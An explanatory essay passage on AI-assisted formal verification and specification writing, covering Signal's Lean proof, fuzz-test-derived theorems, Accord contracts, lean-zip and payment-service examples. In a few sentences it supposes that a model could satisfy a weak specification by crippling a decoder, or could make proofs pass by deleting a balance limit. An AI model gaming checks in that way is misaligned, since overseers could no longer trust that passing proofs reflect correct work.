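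Signal's programmers wrote the code. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers and several models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents based on Google's Gemini then wrote the proofs, and the whole process took four weeks.

About 1.2 million lines of the Lean proof concern the reasoning behind the protocol, as Tom's Hardware describes it, and the other 5.3 million connect that reasoning to the compiled library, instruction by instruction. DeepMind worked on the version for Arm processors, the kind found in most phones. A compiler bug can't silently invalidate a proof about compiled code. But a new version of the compiler may produce different instructions from the same source code, and someone must then adapt the proof.

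Libnanews puts the part that people must trust at about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and the machine description. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it would fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page. Agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for people to recheck. If this means 1% of the Lean code, that is about 65,000 lines.

The researchers tested whether the specification could tell good code from bad by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. That is better evidence than a failed proof of security, which might only mean that the agents had not found the right argument. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

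The analysis found no new vulnerabilities, which is unsurprising because specialists have examined the protocol for years. The project is therefore a better test of what the method can handle than of its ability to find bugs. Signal also had earlier proofs to build on. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of a newer part of the protocol. A computer reruns these proofs whenever Signal's engineers change the code. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged this head start, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

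The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the proof of Signal's encryption code covers only parts of the protocol, including the initial exchange of keys and the mechanism that changes them. Tom's Hardware overstates the result by calling it a complete proof. The proof assumes that the low-level cryptographic code meets its contracts. The work on curve25519-dalek proves contracts of this kind, but for Rust source code, so nobody can simply attach one proof to the other. The proof also excludes the Signal app, with its screens, notifications and stored messages.

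Google would not disclose what the project cost. The four weeks are calendar time, like the five months for curve25519-dalek, so they don't show how many days of expert work the proof took. DeepMind's team says that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". On seL4, by contrast, most of the effort went into the proof and its tools.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

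If specifications now take up most of the work, existing material that can serve as one becomes valuable. Many open-source libraries already have fuzz tests, short pieces of code that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used such tests as the starting point for proofs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude converted the tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 libraries would not crash under stated conditions. An entry point is a place where other software, here a fuzz test, can call the library. The proofs are about compiled code, and Rocq checked them.

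One of the faults was in an image decoder, a program that turns a compressed picture file into pixels. A simple fuzz test for a decoder makes one call:

```
decode(data, length of data)
```

The test shows only that decode did not crash on the files the fuzzer tried, while the theorem covers every file that meets the stated conditions. The fault appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers usually keep their inputs small because small inputs run faster, so they could run for years without trying a file of that size. A signed 32-bit byte count overflows at about 2 gigabytes, so the mistake may have resembled the one in the program for averages.

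Such a specification is easy to obtain but very weak. A decoder that returned a black square for every file would never crash, so it would satisfy the theorem. This matters when a model repairs the code, as Claude did here before proving the new version, because the model could satisfy the same specification by making the decoder refuse any file larger than a megabyte. The library's ordinary tests compare decoded pictures with the correct ones, so they would catch the black square, and a single test with a large picture would catch the size limit.

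If a specification is based on an old fuzz test instead of invented by the model, the model's misunderstandings are less likely to affect both the program and the specification, because the developers who wrote the test had their own idea of how people would call the library.

RBC-Ukraine says the project found hundreds of bugs. They include a counter that could fall below zero and make a decompression program write outside its memory, and a flaw in libexpat, a widely used program for reading XML files. The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. Most computers and phones use other processors, so their users don't run the proved machine code, but they can benefit from the repairs, which developers can apply to the source code for any processor.

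A specification can help even without a formal proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 old bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the faulty source code and asked it to find an input that would trigger the bug. One method was an informal correctness proof, which no proof assistant checks. This method found 8 of the bugs when the model had to infer the rule the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

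| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns such as x instead of specific numbers. The model flagged 13 possible bugs while preparing for symbolic execution, but the tool confirmed only two.

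The experiment probably exaggerates how much a specification would help in practice. The researchers knew which rule each bug had broken and supplied only that rule. A developer checking new code would have to state many rules without knowing which, if any, the code breaks. Several newer models could also recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing the code, though memory alone wouldn't explain why supplying the rule made such a difference.

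### When the model also writes the contracts

Many older programs have no fuzz tests or published standards to work from. In *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could write the contracts for existing C code. Their system, Accord, drafts contracts from a description of what the library should do, tries to prove in Rocq that the code meets them, and revises them when a proof fails. People then review the contracts. Accord proved that 259 functions never access memory they shouldn't, provided that callers obey the contracts and other stated assumptions hold. It also proved the results correct in only two of the study's seven cases, a search structure called a red-black tree and the signature algorithm ML-DSA.

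In one example, a small library stores whole numbers in a list. Its function list_push adds a number at the front, and the initial contract required only that the memory contain some valid list afterwards. The function meets this contract, but so would one that emptied the list. The proof of list_push alone would not reveal this weakness.

A weak contract can cause problems when a program uses several functions together. The function list_length counts the numbers in a list, and its precondition is that the count fits in a 32-bit number. Suppose a program creates a list, pushes two numbers, removes one and then asks for the length. The list now holds one number. But the contract for list_push allows the result to be any list, including one with three billion numbers, so the proof can't establish that calling list_length is safe. The revised contract requires the result to be the new number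 followed by the old list, and the contract for removing a number needs a similar correction. Accord therefore also writes down which sequences of calls the library should permit, and proves that after each call, the precondition of the next one holds.

Li and colleagues estimate that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case. The review found a bug in openHiTLS, an industrial cryptographic library. The model had written a contract that required callers to use certain functions in a particular order, and a reviewer who looked into this restriction found that the code could read outside its memory. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

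### A compression library written by agents

In the compression library lean-zip, AI agents wrote the program as well as the proof. It is a version in Lean of zlib, a library that compresses data in countless other programs. One of its main theorems is a round-trip property, which in simplified notation reads:

if size(data) < 2^30, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

In words, compressing any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The "level" setting controls how much work the program does to shrink the data, and "ok" means that decompression ended without an error. The theorem is far shorter than the program.

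It is also too weak to describe a compression program. If compress and decompress both returned their input unchanged, the theorem would hold, and the proof would take one line. The obvious remedy is to require the compressed file to be shorter than the original, but no program can satisfy that condition for every file. There are 2^n different files of n bits, and the number of shorter files, including the empty one, is

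1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

This is one too few, so at least two of the original files would have the same compressed version, and decompress could return only one of them. Any program that makes some files shorter must therefore make others longer or leave them the same length.

A specification could instead require the output to follow the published zlib format. That would rule out a private format, invented by the agents, that no other program could read, which the round-trip theorem allows. But the zlib format lets a program store data without compressing it, so a program that never made a file smaller could still conform. How well a program compresses depends on the files people actually use, and the practical way to measure it is to run the program on a collection of them. Beyond the round trip, the lean-zip proofs cover parts of the compression method and its error-detecting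 checksum.

The theorem also applies only to compressed data that lean-zip itself produced. Most people decompress files from somebody else, and some of those files may be damaged or malicious. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack with such files. The writer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know anyone had proved the code correct, then had it run 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the Lean code that the agents had written.

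This is weaker evidence for the proof's value than it seems. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without proofs, and Claude itself credited Lean's type system. In addition, the fuzzers tested for crashes, whereas the round-trip theorem rules out wrong data.

Apart from the overflow in Lean's supporting software, the attack found one serious fault. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The ordinary unzip program checks the stated size against the real size of the file, but lean-zip tried to reserve the stated amount of memory and crashed. The fault was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which the agents had not proved any theorems.

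## Choosing which parts of a system to specify formally

Few teams have time to specify everything formally, so they have to choose which parts to specify and how thoroughly. lean-zip's archive reader, which crashed, was probably one of the best parts to specify because it has to accept files from strangers and follows a published format.

### From single examples to generated code

Lahiri arranges specifications on a range that starts with tests and ends with special-purpose languages from which a tool generates the code. Between them are contracts that a program checks as it runs, followed by contracts that a verifier proves. Property-based tests fit near the start. For example, one could check that a payment service moves money between accounts without changing the total.

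| Option | What someone writes | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Moving 30 from an account with 100 to one with 20 leaves 70 and 50 | One transfer | A few minutes |
| Property-based test | "The total stays the same" | Thousands of generated transfers | A good generator |
| Run-time assertion | The same rule, inside the program | Every transfer that customers make | Slower transfers, and a plan for failures |
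| Proved contract | The same rule, with preconditions and invariants | Every permitted transfer | The proof and its upkeep |
| Special-purpose language | A full description in a notation made for the task | Every permitted input | Building the language and its code generator |

A model can do some of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a Python module's code and documentation, infers rules from them, and writes and runs tests of those rules. But a rule inferred from faulty code may include the fault.

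Lahiri's example of using a special-purpose language is 3DGen, a system that produces parsers, programs that split incoming data into its parts. AI agents read an RFC, a prose document that defines an internet protocol, and describe its data format in a language called 3D. A tool generates test messages from the description, and the agents use the test results to correct the description. Another tool, EverParse, then turns it into a C or Rust parser that provably follows the description and uses memory safely. Lahiri reports parsers for 20 standard formats, including DNS's, which is used to look up the network addresses of websites.

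A simple format in 3D might look like this:

```
typedef struct _Message {
  UINT8 length;
  UINT8 text[:byte-size length];
} Message;
```

The first byte of the message gives the length of the text that follows. If that byte is 200 but only 5 bytes of text follow, the generated parser rejects the message. Programmers sometimes forget this check when they write parsers by hand. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in the encryption library OpenSSL let attackers read a server's memory by sending a message with a false length.

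With 3DGen, nobody has to write or review the parser's code, but somebody must compare the description with the RFC. If the standard counts the length byte as part of the length, the description above is wrong, and so is every parser generated from it. Building a language like 3D makes sense only if many people will use it. Network formats share a few building blocks, such as lengths, lists and optional parts, whereas one company's refund policy may be unlike any other.

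### Where a proof is likely to pay

A part of a system is a good candidate for a proved contract if somebody can state its correct behaviour briefly, a failure would do serious damage, and the requirements rarely change. Parsers and cryptography often qualify because they follow published standards. Access rules can too, since "no employee may read another employee's salary" is short and unlikely to change soon. *The Specification Spectrum* lists Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, among the projects that have benefited from Lean proofs.

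Ledgers, which record who owns what, also tend to have short rules. Category Labs proved one such rule for a blockchain design, that any transaction the network accepts must still be able to pay its fee when the network carries it out. This is harder to ensure because the design lets some accounts spend from the reserve that normally guarantees the fee. The proof, written by hand in Rocq in July 2025, took four person-weeks. Category Labs wouldn't be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

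That proof is about a model of the design, and the software itself can still break a rule that everyone has agreed on. In September 2018, Bitcoin's developers found a bug that could have let someone create coins beyond the permitted supply by spending the same transaction input twice, according to In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin's 21 Million Limit Doesn't Enforce Itself*. The engineer Keagan McClelland is now writing parts of Bitcoin's rules in Lean. He compared his version with the real software on 100,000 generated inputs and found no disagreement in the behaviour he tested. By the 3/n rule, the two probably disagree on fewer than 3 in 100,000 inputs generated this way, but that estimate doesn't apply to inputs a thief would choose deliberately.

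A rough calculation can help with the decision. Suppose a proof costs C, each change to the requirements costs m in new proof work, and there are k changes a year. Without the proof, there is a yearly chance p of a failure that costs L. If the proof would prevent that failure, it pays for itself over T years when

T × p × L > C + T × k × m

If a proof costs $20,000 and updating it costs $1,000 per change (both invented figures), proving a ledger that changes twice a year costs $30,000 over five years. This is worthwhile if the proof prevents an average loss of at least $6,000 a year, such as a 1% annual chance of losing $600,000. For a feature that changes every week, the five-year cost would be $280,000, so the proof would have to prevent $56,000 in losses a year. AI lowers the cost of both the initial proof and each update, which makes more parts worth proving, but someone still has to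 decide what each change requires.

User interfaces meet few of the criteria. Nobody can state in logic that a page is easy to understand, a badly placed button rarely does much harm, and designers may soon move it. Music recommendations are similarly hard to specify, because whether a song is a good choice depends on the listener. A music service can still specify narrow rules, such as that a child's account never receives a song marked as explicit. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) also gives social media services as a case where correct behaviour is hard to define.

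The team behind an early product is still finding out what customers want, and may abandon a feature and its specification within a month. Such products also often depend on outside services for maps, log-ins and messages, and a proof would need assumptions about each one. A few examples of the intended behavior and a willingness to fix mistakes are usually enough, unless the product handles something like medical records or other people's money from the start.

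### A payment service

A payment service has parts of each kind. Its most important rule is that a transfer must never create or lose money. A programmer might write a transfer like this:

```
a := balance[from];  b := balance[to]
balance[from] := a − amount
balance[to] := b + amount
```

A transfer between two different accounts leaves the total T unchanged, because the new total is T − amount + amount. But suppose a customer with a balance of 100 sends 30 to herself. The program reads 100 twice, stores 70, and then overwrites it with 130, so she gains 30. Tests with two different customers would miss this bug, but a verifier would find it because it can't prove that the total stays the same when "from" and "to" are equal. The programmer can add a precondition that the accounts differ, or change the code to handle the case.

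The rule about the total is also too weak by itself, since a program that took the money from the wrong customer would obey it. The contract should therefore say that the sender's balance falls by the amount, the recipient's rises by the same amount, and all other balances stay the same. It also needs the precondition that the amount is positive and no more than the sender's balance. Otherwise a customer could "send" −30 and take 30 from the recipient. These contracts cover one transfer at a time, so the database must also prevent simultaneous transfers from interfering.

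Withdrawals involve a bank whose code the team can't inspect. If the service asks the bank to pay out 50 and the connection fails, the service doesn't know whether the bank has paid. Returning the 50 to the customer's balance might pay her twice, and deducting it for good might leave her with nothing. The service can instead mark the 50 as in progress and preserve this invariant:

balances + payouts in progress = deposits − completed payouts

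With deposits of 1,000 and no earlier payouts, both sides start at 1,000. The request moves 50 from the balances to the payouts in progress, so the left side stays at 1,000. If the bank confirms the payment, both sides fall to 950. If it refuses, the 50 returns to the balances. If it doesn't reply, the 50 stays in the payouts in progress.

The team can prove that its own code preserves the invariant, but the figures match the real money only if the bank's messages are accurate. Run-time checks are the sensible choice here. The program can check that each reply refers to a payout in progress and gives the right amount and currency, and it can compare its records with the bank's statement every night. If a check fails, the program should leave the money marked as in progress and alert a person.

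People can try the screens to judge whether a customer can tell the fee from the amount and whether she will notice which of two contacts named Chris she is about to pay. If she enters 1,000 when she meant 10.00, the ledger will move the wrong amount without breaking its contract. The team can still add an assertion that the amount on the confirmation screen equals the amount in the request.

### A rule without a proof

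A team may benefit from writing down a rule even if it lacks the resources to prove that its program follows the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. In Anthropic's experiment with 21 old bugs, Claude Mythos 5 used informal correctness arguments to find 8 of them without being given the rules, and all 21 when given the rule behind each bug.

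The rise from 8 to 21 is unlikely to be due to chance. If supplying the rule made no difference, each of the other 13 bugs would have been as likely to be found only without the rule as only with it, and all 13 would be found only with it about once in 8,000 times. Bugs from the same project may be alike, which makes this evidence somewhat weaker. The difference between those 8 bugs and the 11 that code review found without the rules is much less informative. Even if code review found the same 8 bugs and 3 more, a gap like that would arise by chance one time in eight. These results therefore give a team good reason to state its rules, but little reason to prefer either method.

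The benchmark is also narrow. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the 21 bugs came from two projects, SQLite and image-png. The model had three runs at each bug, with up to 1,000 inputs per run. An input counted if the faulty and repaired versions handled it differently. Because the model had many attempts and a repaired program was used to check them, the scores don't show how many false alarms a developer would have to examine. They also don't show how well the methods work on a company's private code.

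Newer models may depend less on a supplied rule. In code review without the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 of the 21 bugs, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from models remembering the bugs. Mythos 5.2 found 10 of the 12 bugs that at least one model could recall without seeing the code, but only 5 of the 9 that no model recalled.

The researchers also used informal correctness arguments to look for bugs in current software. They found more than 100 in Linux's eBPF verifier, which decides whether a small program may safely run inside the operating system, and several dozen in the Rust compiler, including one that let supposedly safe code access freed memory. The method may have worked well on these programs because both enforce safety rules that are easy to state.

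Without a stated rule, models can give different answers about whether something is a bug. The security firm Echo gave three models the same open-source libraries, and only one of 121 possible flaws appeared on all three lists, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws*. GLM-5.3 rated one flaw "Critical", while GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same behaviour as documented and therefore not a bug. Each model ran only once, and the libraries' maintainers had not confirmed the findings, but the results are a reason not to draw general conclusions from Mythos 5 alone.

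### Arguments about how far to go

Will Wilson, chief executive of the testing company Antithesis, doubts that proofs can do as much as their supporters hope. According to Inc. Russia, he points out that a proof can't protect a system from hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the code.

Wilson has an interest in this argument, because Antithesis sells tests. In a press release, Antithesis (2026) announced that it had raised $105 million in a funding round led by a customer, the trading firm Jane Street, and promoted its tests as a way for AI agents to correct their own code. But independent evidence supports his argument. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs in the code around the proved parts, and both faults in lean-zip were outside what its proofs covered.

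This is a good reason to test proved software, but a weak reason not to prove it. Wilson's own company, Antithesis, uses both methods. Its *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes work that combines formal models with tests on two widely used libraries for Raft, a method by which several computers agree on the same data. Hillel Wayne, who joined the company after working on formal methods, writes for Antithesis (2026) that testing and proof are different trade-offs, and rejects the idea that testing is a primitive stage on the way to proof. In the payment service, for example, a proof covers transfers that no tester would think of, while a test with a failing disk covers a fault that the proof's assumptions exclude.

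June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may feel falsely secure if AI writes the specifications. Their company sells expert verification, so it may lose business if customers rely on AI instead. But Qian and colleagues' results support the warning, since nearly four in ten of the programs that passed had an incomplete specification.

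Google DeepMind's work on Signal is a partial answer, because human experts reviewed every specification the models helped write. However, Google sells the models that wrote the proofs, so it has an incentive to promote them. A small company may also be unable to hire reviewers of that quality, and Andronick and Klein's warning would then apply to it more than to Google. Such a company is probably safer with one short ledger contract that an accountant can follow than with 200 generated contracts that nobody has read.

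Metz also objects that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application. For unexpected inputs, this is an argument for proof, because the transfer contract covers a customer paying herself even if nobody imagined that she would. But designers may also fail to imagine a kind of harm, and a transfer that causes it can still meet the contract. For example, a fraudster can persuade a customer to send him her savings, or someone can send an ex-partner a penny at a time with an abusive message attached to each payment.

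Supporters of proof accept at least some of these limits. According to Inc. Russia, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, agrees that proof won't solve every problem but considers it an important defence against cyberattacks. Ethereum has a stake in secure code, and its ledger is the kind of software best suited to proof.

Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey of &Truth are more ambitious. Barrett argues that the methods behind recent proofs in mathematics can also verify software, and told Metz, "It is possible to do something that was not possible before." Sergey compares verification to the calculations engineers make before they build a bridge. He says the techniques for software have long existed, but developers struggled to use them on a large scale. &Truth has raised $70 million to automate this work, so both men have a financial interest in these claims.

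The results on curve25519-dalek and Signal support Barrett's claim that something new has become possible, but they come from cryptography, which has unusually exact rules. Sergey's comparison is also limited, because bridge builders' calculations cover only the loads they consider. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because its designers had not foreseen that a steady wind could make the deck twist. In software, the conditions to consider are usually much easier to list for a ledger than for a social network.

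### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof can fail even if nobody has changed the program. About seven years earlier, Quentin Ochem, product chief at AdaCore, had proved some secure memory-copying code written in SPARK, a programming language with built-in contracts. The code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer verify it. Ochem (2026) explains in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* that a new version may search for proofs differently, so some become easier to find and others harder.

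Ochem knew how to repair the proof but expected it to take several days, so he kept putting it off. In 2026 he gave the code and his original article to an AI agent, which fixed the proof in about an hour with a few hints. He then had it simplify the proof so that the prover's time limit could be cut from 600 seconds to 120. The agent spent most of its time waiting for the prover, which costs less than running a large model.

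This is a single success described by an executive of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. The code also contained many assertions that explained why it was correct, so the agent had much less to work out than it would with an unfamiliar program. Even so, this kind of repair suits an agent well, because nobody has to study the new assertions if the prover accepts the new proof and a comparison shows that the code and contract haven't changed.

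A company can also postpone the problem by keeping the old version of the prover, but then it misses bug fixes. Until recently, the cost of renewing a proof could discourage companies from improving the code. Apple verified its cryptographic library, but its specialists have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia.

A changed requirement takes more human work, because the old contract is no longer the right target. Suppose the payment service decides to let customers overdraw their accounts by up to 100. The precondition for a transfer changes from amount ≤ balance[from] to

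amount ≤ balance[from] + 100

The change takes a minute, but the minimum balance in the specification must go from zero to −100, and any proof that relied on the old minimum may fail. A proof might fail for a function that stores balances as unsigned numbers, which can't be negative, or for the calculation of interest. These failures are useful because they show the team where the code depends on the old rule. A test suite would reveal those places only if somebody had tested them with a negative balance.

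Other changes affect the main rule. If the service adds a second currency, a customer might exchange 100 euros for 108 dollars. The ledger's total then rises by 8, so the old invariant rejects a valid transaction. The team could instead require the total in each currency to stay the same. The customer's 100 euros go to the company's euro account, and 108 dollars go from the company's dollar account to the customer, so neither total changes. An agent may be able to repair all the proofs, but a person has to approve the new invariant and check it against known answers and deliberately wrong programs, as with the original.

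Lahiri counts changes like these among the open problems. A request such as "add caching" describes only what should change, while the existing code, tests and specifications describe what should probably stay the same. An agent told to add overdrafts and make the proofs pass could delete the lower limit on balances, so a person should approve every changed line of the specification, which for the overdraft means only two or three lines.
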